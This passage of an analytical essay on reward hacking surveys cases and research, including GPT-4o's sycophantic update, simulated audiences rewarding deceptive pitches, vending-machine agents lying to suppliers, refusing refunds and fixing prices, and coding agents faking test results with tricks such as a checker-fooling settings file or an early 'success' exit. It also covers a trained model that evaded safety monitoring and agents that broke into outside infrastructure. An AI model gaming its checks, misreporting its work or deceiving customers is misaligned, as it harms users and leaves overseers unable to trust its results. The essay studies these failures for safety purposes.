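The second reward model can expose text that exploits the first one's mistakes, but not an ad that earns real clicks by misleading people, because both models learned from clicks. Jiang and colleagues explain in a footnote that clicks are a proxy for the true goal, purchases, which are too rare to give a clear signal.

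### What Meta's live test measured

Meta tested AdLlama for ten weeks in early 2024 on 34,849 American advertisers. About half received its suggestions, and the rest received those of a model that only imitated curated ads. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7 percent, from about 3.1 to 3.3 percent of views. The estimate is imprecise, since the published standard error gives a 95 percent range of just under 1 to about 13 percent.

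Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5 percent more versions of their ads. Meta's delivery system favours whichever version performs best, so some of the extra clicks may have come from giving that system more versions to choose from.

Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but they report only clicks, views, and the number of ads and versions. Suppose 10,000 views bring 310 clicks and 10 percent of clickers buy something, for 31 sales. A 6.7 percent increase brings clicks to 331, but if the livelier wording attracts more people who are only curious and 9 percent of clickers buy, sales fall to about 30. A relative drop of just over 6 percent in the share of clickers who buy would cancel the gain.

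The study doesn't report whether the new ads were accurate or whether buyers were happy with what they bought. AdLlama meets the first two parts of the test for reward hacking, but without that information nobody outside Meta can tell whether it meets the third. An advertiser has to approve each version, which should catch mistakes about the product, though a dishonest advertiser might welcome them.

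AdLlama learned from a single batch of past results for human-written ads. Jiang and colleagues suggest also training it on the results of AdLlama's own ads, so that it could discover kinds of wording no advertiser had tried. This would probably raise clicks further, and it would also optimize the model more strongly for the proxy.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update is a clearer case, because the company itself decided that the model had got worse. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update, to GPT-4o, added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

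Adding a useful signal to the reward can change which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The honest reply scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66, if thumbs ratings make up 20 percent of the reward, but the flattering one does, by 0.72 to 0.68, if they make up 40 percent. OpenAI believes something like this happened when the combined changes in the update weakened the main signal, which had been limiting *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear).

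The new model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on Friday 25 April. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

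The update had passed OpenAI's checks. Offline tests of skills such as mathematics and coding generally looked good, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the model. OpenAI judges such trials by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model that had learned to earn approval would do well on these measures, so the trial couldn't independently check the new reward. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it because users had responded well, and later called the decision "the wrong call".

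OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process. It promised to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a release even when trial results look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some models early.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI reported no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the ratings were plausibly a cause of the sycophancy but perhaps not the main one. With that reservation, the case passes the test because ratings were part of the reward, trial users approved of the model, and it behaved in a way that OpenAI's published guidelines discourage.

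The case also weakens the argument that companies should replace clicks with what users say they want. A thumbs-up is much closer to a stated preference than a click, but people often give it moments after reading the answer, before they know whether the advice was good.

### Training on simulated customers and voters

Neither company published a comparison of its model's honesty before and after it learned from approval. El and Zou (2025) made such a comparison in *Moloch's Bargain*, using simulated audiences. They had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, write sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

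The model wrote two versions of a text about each product, candidate or article. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played twenty people with different life stories, each of whom picked a favourite. El and Zou trained the writing model to produce more text like the majority's choice. In a variant that worked better on average, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful, but the simulated audience saw only the finished messages, so it couldn't penalize an invented detail that sounded convincing. If 2 percent of drafts contain an invention, and such a draft beats an honest one 60 percent of the time, about 2.4 percent of the winning drafts will contain an invention, and the model learns from the winners. In one example, the trained model advertised a watch case as soft silicone, although there was no silicone in the product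 description. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80, when the figure in the article was at least 78.

The paper's abstract sometimes pairs a gain from one model with a harm from another. The table pairs gains and harms from the same model, using the variant with audience comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged which messages were deceptive.

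| Task | Model | Gain | Type of deception | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresenting the product | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresenting the product | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |
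| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |

The abstract gives these changes as relative increases, which makes some of them look larger than they are. Qwen's disinformation on social media rose substantially, by 189 percent, from about 17 posts in 1,024 to 49. Llama's misrepresentation in sales rose by 14 percent, but that was only three or four more pitches in 1,024. Llama's disinformation on social media fell while its engagement rose.

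El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of harmful behaviour, which both increased in the two models. Counting populism as a harm is debatable, since a candidate may sincerely hold populist views. The stronger objection to the models' populist rhetoric is that they adopted it because it won votes.

When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by traits such as age, education and income, the results were less consistent. Populism and misrepresentation still rose, by 19 and 18 percent on average. Disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly. The effect of training on approval therefore seems to depend on the audience.

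Real people preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent), very close to the result with simulated customers. The persuasive effect therefore carries over to humans, but the test doesn't show that deception produced it. GPT-4o found misrepresentation in fewer than 3 percent of the trained model's pitches, so most of the gain must have come from something else in the writing. A seller who removed the false claims would probably keep nearly all of the gain.

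El and Zou point out that real customers might also discourage deception, because they can use outside knowledge and punish a seller who makes things up. But reviews and returns would come some time after the purchase, so a reward based on the initial choice would leave them out.

### A simulated shop

Language models can also mislead people for profit when they have only been told to make money, not trained to. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has models run a simulated vending machine. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) presented the first version as a test of whether a model could stay coherent over a long task. In *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to find suppliers, negotiate by email, stock the machine and set prices. Suppliers may try to cheat it, and unhappy customers may demand refunds. The model is told that only its final bank balance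 counts. In an "arena" version, several models run competing machines at the same location.

In an early 2026 test of running a vending machine business, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with an average of just over $8,000, well ahead of its rivals, according to Futurism. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model avoided paying refunds and coordinated prices with competitors.

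Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (roughly, "Claude Opus 5 became 'ruthless' while running a vending machine"), describes an arena game from July. All the models paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. It then cut its own price to $2.14, and Claude Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight.

This trick can nearly triple a machine's daily profit. If three machines split 90 sales a day evenly at $2.15, each earns 65 cents on each of 30 bottles, or $19.50. A machine that takes all 90 sales at $2.14 earns $57.60.

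According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Opus 5 invented rival quotes to get lower prices from suppliers and broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT and one for Kimi. It paid customers a total of $8.54 over six arena runs.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports results for September's models. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows it made the number up on purpose.

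| Model | Average final balance | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Proposed or joined price cartels in all six arena games |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Rejected cartels, but lied to suppliers and refused refunds |

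In one run, Opus 5.5 reduced the prices it had paid its previous distributor by about a fifth, then told a new supplier that the distributor had charged the lower amounts.

The model that made the most money was the one that never lied, so the goal didn't require dishonesty. Honesty didn't reliably go with profit either. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no deception by Claude Opus 4.8 and less collusion than in earlier Claude models, but Opus 4.8 also earned less.

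### Why an instruction is weaker evidence than a training reward

In Vending-Bench, as in the trading contests, the goal comes from the prompt and the model isn't trained on its results, so lying profitably in one run doesn't make it more likely to lie in the next. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard target "may learn" that complaints and ethical limits make no difference to the outcome. A model could notice this during a run, but it wouldn't retain it afterwards.

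The models also behaved differently despite having the same goal, so the instruction can't be the whole explanation. The rest must come from how their developers built and trained them. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) suggests that models misbehave when their training environments have rewarded misbehavior. This is a reasonable guess, but the benchmark can't confirm it because it compares finished models that differ in many ways. El and Zou's experiment is better evidence about training rewards because it compares the same model before and after training, although its models were much smaller and its audiences were simulated.

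The small number of runs is another weakness. In separate business simulations, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8. If the two models were equally prone to collusion, a gap at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

Some models also recognise that the shop is a simulation. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because customers were "part of the simulation anyway". It may treat real customers better, or it may only have been using the simulation as an excuse. In one run, it reasoned that price-fixing was unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", but later considered proposing a pricing agreement with "plausible deniability".

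By November, this awareness was also affecting scores. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) (roughly, "AI runs a vending machine for a year: Claude guesses it's in an exam and ranks 12th") reports that Claude Fable 5.2 recalled details from the paper about the benchmark. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and that customer complaints were test questions. It also placed only small orders, so it missed bulk discounts. Its suspicions were partly correct, since the benchmark's published description mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands.

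To test directly whether a profit reward makes a model lie more, researchers could train one copy of a model on its final balance, leave another copy without that training, and count the lies each tells. Testing with real customers would help show how a model treats people when a profit is at stake. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise their own businesses and compete to make the most profit in the real world. The early results include a Santa-themed site with four sales and a loss of $177, and a same-day printer of funeral programmes with two sales and a loss of $503. These businesses have had too few customers to provide more than a little evidence about how models treat them.

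## Are these failures central to AI safety or a collection of anecdotes?

Most of the cases so far come from simulations and research systems, or involve harms that are hard to measure, but many researchers still rank reward hacking among the main problems in AI safety. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls managing the gap between complicated human goals and the goals people can give a machine "a central problem in the field of artificial intelligence".

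People who see these failures as central to AI safety argue that an optimiser can game almost any proxy and that stronger optimisation does more damage, so their case doesn't depend on any single example. They add that today's best models already cheat when they can. If this argument is right, the problem will grow as AI improves.

### When is a proxy safe to maximise?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. If J(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns, this means that there are two policies, π and π′, for which

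J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) but J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" (Skalse et al., 2022) proves that when an agent can choose its actions at random, with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable except in two trivial cases: the proxy ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score.

In their cleaning robot example, the owner values each of three clean rooms at 1. A proxy reward that counts the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is safe as long as the robot either always cleans a room or never does. It is no longer safe if the robot can also clean a room on only some days. Under one policy, the robot cleans the attic and the kitchen every day and the bedroom on 19 days out of 20, which scores 1.95 a day on the proxy and is worth 2.95 to the owner. Under another, it cleans the attic and the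 bedroom every day but never the kitchen, which scores 2 and is worth 2. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy score by 0.05 and lowers the value to the owner by 0.95.

The reason is geometric. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so policies with equal reward lie on a flat surface. Unless the surfaces for the proxy and the true reward are parallel, some change in policy always raises one reward and lowers the other. An agent that can adjust its action probabilities slightly can make that change.

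The result holds even if we consider only policies that come within any fixed distance of the best possible proxy score, as both of the robot's policies do, or only policies that nearly always take the same action.

The exception is a finite list of policies, such as all those that never randomise in an environment with finitely many situations and actions. Skalse and colleagues proved that a safe and non-trivial proxy exists for any such list with at least two policies that behave differently. A feed that sorts posts by score never randomises, so it could in principle have one. But the proof finds the proxy by gradually altering the true reward until two policies that it scored differently are tied, and a company can't do this if it doesn't know the true reward.

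A hackable proxy does not always lead to hacking. The robot could clean all three rooms and still score 2, so nothing in the reward makes it skip the kitchen. The definition also covers some harmless cases, as Skalse and colleagues admit. A reward for washing dishes is hackable if some behaviour would neglect the dishes and solve climate change, but no dishwashing robot will learn to do that.

### What happens to the omitted terms?

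Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied how much harm can result when a reward omits something the designer values. In their example, the value of a feed to its designer is the sum of four quantities: advertising revenue, engagement quality, the diversity of posts and the well-being of the community. They model users' limited attention by requiring that the squares of these quantities add up to no more than 100. The reward counts only revenue and engagement quality, which are easier to measure.

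The table shows how such a feed changes from an invented starting point, a newest-first ranking with high diversity and well-being. No value can fall below zero.

| Stage | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

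At first the optimisation helps, because early gains in revenue use little attention. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of attention, but raising it from 6 to 7 uses 13, which have to come from diversity and well-being. The reward has no term for either, so the optimisation continues until both reach zero.

In the table, the damage stops at 14.14 because the omitted terms can't go below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if an omitted term can fall far enough, the outcome will eventually be worse than any given level, whichever attributes the reward counts and however the machine pursues them. The proof assumes that the proxy never changes and that the machine increases it as far as possible. It also assumes that any big enough change to the world, in any direction, is either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every amount, the set of possible states worth at least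 that amount must be compact.) This holds, for example, when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last.

These conditions can fail. Suppose a household has ten hours of a robot's time and values an hour of cooking as much as an hour of cleaning, however many hours of each it already has. A robot rewarded only for cleaning will clean for all ten hours, and the household loses nothing. Few people value things this way, so the conditions seem realistic for feeds and household robots, but nobody has measured them in either.

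Adding the missing terms to the reward doesn't guarantee safety. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) extends the model to an agent that cares about all the same attributes as people, and finds conditions under which its favourite state could still be the one people like least. This establishes that such rewards exist, but not how often a sensible designer would write one.

### Proxies that work until someone optimises them

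Designers usually pick a proxy because it has tracked what they want under ordinary behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues call this ordinary behaviour the *base policy*, and they define reward hacking as training a policy on the proxy and getting less true reward than the base policy gets.

In their traffic example, a program controls a few of the cars on a highway, and its reward is the average speed of all cars. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and two are waiting to join it. If the two merge, everyone slows to 50 kilometres an hour. If they stay stopped on the ramp permanently, the other 18 travel at 60 and the average is 54, so the proxy is higher even though two cars never reach their destinations. Average speed looked like a sound measure in ordinary traffic because human drivers almost never stop permanently on a ramp.

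The trained cars in the simulation blocked the ramps, and the true reward, based on total commuting time, was about 25 times worse than with cars that drove roughly as people do. True reward also fell below the base policy's level in a pandemic simulator, a simulated diabetes patient, a toy gardening task and a language model. This five-out-of-five result isn't a failure rate, because Laidlaw and colleagues mostly took the tasks from earlier demonstrations of reward hacking.

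### Do more capable agents hack more?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) ran an early systematic test in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks, trained neural networks of different sizes on each proxy, and scored the networks on the true reward. Depending on the task, the largest network had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest.

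| Task | Proxies tested | True reward fell as networks grew | Fell abruptly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid (a video game) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin doses | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

In the traffic experiment, small networks slowed the other cars slightly to let a car merge, but above a certain size, the networks abruptly switched to parking it on the ramp. An engineer who had tested only the small networks would have had no warning. Checking the correlation between the proxy and the true reward beforehand wouldn't have given much warning either, because the two were strongly correlated in most cases.

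In Riverraid, one proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and also scored more points under the ordinary scoring, so the flaw did no harm. The other proxy gave too little weight to smooth flying. The table lists it as harmless, but the true reward fell when Pan and colleagues trained the agent for longer.

The insulin result depends on whose objective is the true one. The proxy was the patient's health risk, and the true reward was the cost of treatment from the point of view of a patient short of money. Larger networks reduced the risk but used more insulin. At the prices Pan and colleagues used, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger networks' extra doses cost more than they saved. Laidlaw and colleagues used the same simulator with cost as the proxy and health as the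 true reward, a version most people would find more worrying.

These were small networks with flaws the researchers had added on purpose. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern in small language models, which began to cheat about when their true reward levelled off or started to fall.

Larger models don't always do worse, however. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming jobs, from a small text parser to an entire operating system kernel. The agents could run visible tests that each checked one feature. Hidden tests checked the same features in combination. *SpecBench* measures reward hacking as the gap between the share of visible tests passed and the share of hidden tests passed. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger models had smaller gaps.

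That measure also picks up incompetence. A program that passes all the visible tests and 60 percent of the hidden ones has a gap of 40 points, whether the agent memorised the answers or just wrote buggy code. Some agents did cheat, including one that produced a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the expected answers in a table. But weaker models also write more unintentional bugs, which may be why the gap shrinks as models improve.

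Zhao and colleagues also found that letting an agent search longer for a better program didn't close the gap, and in several settings widened it in the worst cases. Pan and colleagues had treated larger networks and longer training as two kinds of "optimization power". For language models, it seems better to separate capability from search, because a more capable model may understand better what the user wants, while more search against the same tests gives any model more chances to find a program that passes them without working.

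### Coding agents

Reward hacking is easiest to study in coding agents, because the proxy is usually a set of automatic tests and anyone can check whether the program works. In 2025 METR found that OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7 percent of runs on one large set of tasks. On a set of research tasks it cheated in about 30 percent of runs, including every run of one task. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on the research tasks because the model could read the whole scoring program, though those tasks were also harder.

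*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a newer test that covers more kinds of work, tested nine current agents on tasks they were expected to do honestly but had an opportunity to cheat on. In one, the agent has to work out where a photograph was taken from what it can see, but the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. Noticing the pointer doesn't count as cheating, but trying to open the file does. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating score ranged from 11 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78 percent for Grok 4.7.

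One example would be hard to explain as confusion. Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein so that a manager could assess its ability, and its first designs all failed. It found where a colleague's designs were, reasoned that using them would misrepresent its own capabilities and that it shouldn't look, but opened the file in its next step.

Phan and colleagues report that earlier models cheated less on matched tasks even when they found the opportunity, which fits the idea that the problem grows with capability. But cheating rates vary widely among current agents, and Claude Opus 5.5 cheats relatively little despite being a capable model, so developers evidently have a good deal of control over the behavior. The rates also depend on how the task is worded. In a chess game, changing one sentence of the instructions sharply reduced cheating.

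These tests measure what finished models do when given a goal in a prompt. Finding out whether rewards cause the behaviour requires training a model on rewards it can get by cheating. Anthropic did this on a large scale in 2026. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* describes how the company trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of its own training environments that it knew were hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade safety monitoring, but it behaved well in tests with no clear grader.

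*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) also found that models became more misaligned on other tests at about the time they learned to hack. Misalignment didn't increase in this way in training runs where the model never learned to hack. The researchers didn't decide which runs would hack, so some other difference between the runs could have contributed to the misalignment.

Real systems have had problems too. According to Phan and colleagues, Anthropic rolled back a training run after its agents learned to game a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a test with reduced safeguards compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure and then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Phan and colleagues, citing OpenAI, list reward gaming as a contributing factor.

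### Hacks that spread from one agent to another

Companies increasingly have several agents work on the same code, and one agent's cheating can then influence the others. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) first trained four small open models on programming problems with a checker that could be fooled. One trick was to add a settings file that made the checker report failed tests as passed. Another was to end the program early with a signal meaning "success". The researchers counted a submission as a hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the weak checker and failed a strict one.

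All four models learned to cheat although their instructions didn't mention it, but they had already read documents about the testing software. In a variant that described the tricks in the instructions, forbidding them delayed and reduced the cheating but didn't prevent it.

Hu and colleagues then showed other models the cheating models' programs, presented as a teammate's work on different problems. After seeing ten examples that mostly used the settings file, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 85 percent of its own programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 77 percent. The rate was 17 percent for Claude Opus 5 and under 1 percent for GPT-5.5. Most of the open models hardly ever copied the trick, perhaps because some of them couldn't.

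On hard problems, the cheating sometimes continued after the original model was gone and the remaining models were learning only from one another. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the early-exit trick became more common along the chain, and the code included more persuasive excuses for it.

Part of this may be innocent copying. A settings file looks like something the team is supposed to reuse, while the early exit looks out of place in a solution and spread much less at first. But either way, users would get programs that don't work, and the second model didn't need a reward to pick up the trick.

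### Do the famous examples mislead?

Collections of reward hacking examples, such as the 26 anecdotes in *AI Finds A Way*, contain the cases that somebody found surprising enough to write down. Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* describes how one case ended up on DeepMind's list of specification gaming. A researcher posted a video of a simulated cheetah that had found a flashy way to exploit its simulator, and the thread went viral. Videos of simulated cheetahs running normally don't get this kind of attention. These lists can therefore show that reward hacking happens, but not how often, however long they are.

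The best evidence comes from studies that also report the cases where nothing went wrong. Four of Pan and colleagues' nine proxies did no harm as networks grew, and METR found no reward hacking in more than 99 percent of o3's runs on its larger set of tasks. The failure rates are far less dramatic than the anecdotes, but they aren't close to zero.

These studies also have selection problems, since Pan and colleagues wrote bad proxies deliberately and Phan and colleagues planted the opportunities to cheat. The audit of driving rewards described earlier comes closer to a fair sample because it used published rewards unchanged. Seven of the nine rewards gave a higher score to a car that crashes halfway than to one that stays parked. That is a high rate of flawed rewards, though the audit didn't count how many of the cars went on to exploit them.

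Selection can also hide cases. When METR used two methods to look for cheating in the same runs, each missed some cases that the other caught. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) similarly objects that researchers often rely on one language model to judge another's reasoning after the event. A trading firm whose agent had gamed its reward would also not want to disclose it.

### Most systems don't optimise that hard

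The theorems describe what could happen across all policies or after unlimited optimisation. Real training stops much earlier and tries only a tiny fraction of the possible policies. In the example of the feed with four attributes, the proxy can rise from 2 to 14 before the designer is worse off than at the start. On those numbers, a company that optimised a bad proxy only partway would benefit. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had so far usually been avoidable in practice.

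Some recent experiments support this. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* tried many ways of using reinforcement learning to teach mid-sized open models to cheat. The models learned very slowly or not at all, unless the instructions told them to look for hacks.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) compared training on ordinary coding tasks with training on tasks that reward cheating. The researchers then tested two models on problems whose tests conflict with the instructions, which makes cheating the easy way to pass. Both models cheated more after training on tasks that reward it. On one set of problems, the first model cheated 52 percent of the time after that training and 0.5 percent after ordinary training, while the second cheated 13 percent and 6.4 percent of the time. The 6.4 percent was higher than the second model's rate before training, so ordinary coding tasks may teach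 a little cheating too. On another set of problems, however, ordinary training reduced cheating in both models.

I think this is the sceptics' best objection, but it is less reassuring than it seems. The amount of optimisation needed to do harm depends on how hard the harmful policy is to find. An agent only has to compare two averages to end up betting its whole account on a favourable coin. The exploits were hard for EleutherAI's models to find, but Hu and colleagues' models, which had been trained on text about the testing software, found them within 500 training steps. The strongest current models have been trained on a great deal of text about testing software.

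Limited optimisation also gives a false sense of security. In the first half of the feed example, the proxy and the feed's true value rise together, so a sensible engineer would conclude that the proxy works and push it further. Pan and colleagues' traffic networks looked fine until they reached a certain size. To rely on weak optimisation, a company has to know roughly where the turning point is and avoid adding computing power that would take the system past it.

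### What if the company wants the engagement?

Critics of the big platforms can object that focusing on proxies excuses the companies. A feed that perfectly measured and maximised its owner's long-term profit would have no gap between proxy and objective, yet it would still make people furious if furious users were more profitable than contented ones. In that case, any improvement in how well it served its owner would make matters worse. On this view, the fault lies in what the company is paid for, and research on better rewards does not address it.

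That is right for some cases. The New Mexico judge found that harm to teenagers followed from what Meta designed its ranking to do. A more accurate measure of engagement wouldn't help those teenagers, but laws, lawsuits and taxes might.

But a company usually wants more than one thing. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell count a company among those who can suffer from an incomplete reward, and in their example revenue is one of four things the designer cares about. Facebook removed the extra weight on angry reactions, X's head of product complained about the ragebait that its reply predictor was causing, and OpenAI withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered people. In each case the company decided that its own measure had produced results it didn't want.

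The objection also does not apply to the evidence from coding agents. No customer wants a program that fakes its test results, and customers will complain to a developer who sells one. Yet models from several companies still cheat, years after their developers learned of the problem and despite a commercial reason to fix it.

### Disasters that don't qualify

Knight Capital's $460 million loss and Uber's fatal crash in Arizona often come up in discussions of misaligned machines. Neither was reward hacking by the test used here, because no system in either case had learned to raise a proxy measure. The flash crash is a doubtful example. The language models that lost money in trading contests failed to achieve their goal, which is different from reward hacking.

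The main argument rests on the theorems and the experiments on coding agents, so it still holds without these examples. Removing them does change what we can conclude about trading agents and robots. In those two fields, the documented damage has come mostly from ordinary software faults and poor human decisions, so a firm that worried about its reward function but neglected its software updates would have its priorities wrong.

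The break-in at Hugging Face is a better candidate for a serious incident that passes the test. The agents were working towards a result their testers had set, and an outside company suffered. But reward gaming was only one cause, and the decision to reduce the safeguards was another.

### The claim that survives

Nobody has shown that every incomplete reward ends in disaster. The theorem that comes closest applies only when a fixed proxy is optimised without limit, and companies such as Facebook, YouTube and X have repeatedly changed their proxies.

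There is good evidence for a narrower claim, that a capable agent trained hard on a score it can raise by cheating will often learn to cheat, sometimes after a period in which the score looked sound. Anthropic's experiment and those of Hu and colleagues demonstrate the cause directly by training models on such scores. Developers now use automatic scores to train agents for many kinds of work, so reward hacking is central to the safety of language models. In feeds, reward hacking and company incentives both contribute to the failures. For trading agents and robots, reward hacking is a good reason for caution, though there are few confirmed cases.

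METR considers the cheating it observed in o3 relatively benign, because it was blatant and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways. METR argues that such cheating would most plausibly cause problems directly by making it harder to hand safety research over to AI systems. Research on making AI more capable has clear measures of success, such as how fast a program runs, but safety research mostly lacks them. Agents that game their scores could therefore speed up capabilities research while producing safety research that only looks good. METR sees a bigger risk in training, where a flawed reward might favour models that scheme over well-behaved ones, which are unlikely to cheat for reward.

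How urgent reward hacking is depends partly on what share of training environments can be hacked. Anthropic knew of at least 80 hackable environments among those it uses to train its models, but outsiders don't know the total. Cheating would be a routine part of what its models learn if the total were a few hundred, but a nuisance if it were a hundred thousand.

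## Which remedies work, and what does each cost?

Engineers have five main ways to stop a system from gaming its reward. They can add to the reward what it leaves out, set a limit on harm during training, keep the policy close to one they already trust, base the reward on a different signal, or impose limits on the system that training can't change. Each requires the designer to know something different, such as how heavily to penalize a crash or the highest acceptable crash rate, and each goes wrong if the designer gets that wrong.

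### Adding the missing term

In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) tried the most direct remedy, adding penalties to the reward, on a simulated agent that traded euros against dollars. The reward was a weighted sum of eleven components. Profit after costs had a weight of 1. Most of the others were penalties, including those for drawdown (0.05), trading too often (0.02), adding to a losing position (0.12) and forced liquidation, in which the broker closes every position (2.00). Saidd trained one agent on profit alone and six more on progressively larger sets of components.

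| Variant | Return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (profit only) | 27.8% | 10.5% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 12.2% | 8.6% | 0.24 |
| 3 | 41.2% | 5.4% | 0.64 |
| 4 | 43.2% | 5.7% | 0.69 |
| 5 | 41.7% | 4.1% | 0.59 |
| 6 | 24.6% | 7.7% | 0.41 |
| 7 (all eleven) | 57.1% | 2.3% | 0.77 |

The full reward did best on every measure, and every variant with penalties had a smaller drawdown than profit alone. But the results didn't improve steadily. A developer who added penalties in this order and stopped at the first setback would have gone back to profit alone, and one who got as far as the sixth variant might have concluded that penalties were useless.

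These figures are weak evidence for any particular reward. Saidd trained each variant once, from a single random starting point, and scored it on the same 2022 to 2024 prices it had learned from. The data included a year of later prices, but the study never used them for testing. Luck could account for much of the difference between variants. With the full reward but a slightly different learning algorithm, the return dropped from 57.1 percent to 24.6 percent. In another of the paper's experiments, an agent that seems to have had the same reward and choice of actions earned 13.1 percent.

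A term in the reward formula can also count for less than its weight suggests. Saidd clipped the total reward for each step to between −1 and 1 to keep learning stable, so forced liquidation can't push a step's reward below −1, even though its weight is 2.

Even a correct reward may not produce the right policy. In *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, Wong and Campajola (2026) trained agents to play a broker in a trading game that mathematicians had already solved, using a reward that matched the broker's expected payoff. The better of two network designs came close to the known solution when there were no random client orders, but both missed it when there were, although separate training on the correct answers showed that the networks could represent them. The agents' own estimates didn't reliably distinguish a good action from a slightly worse one, and potential-based shaping didn't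 reliably help. If a trading agent still does badly after a developer has repaired its reward, the developer shouldn't assume that another penalty is missing.

### Setting a limit on harm

A penalty requires the designer to say how bad a crash is compared with a successful delivery. With a constraint, the designer decides how many crashes to accept. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) writes the problem as

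maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

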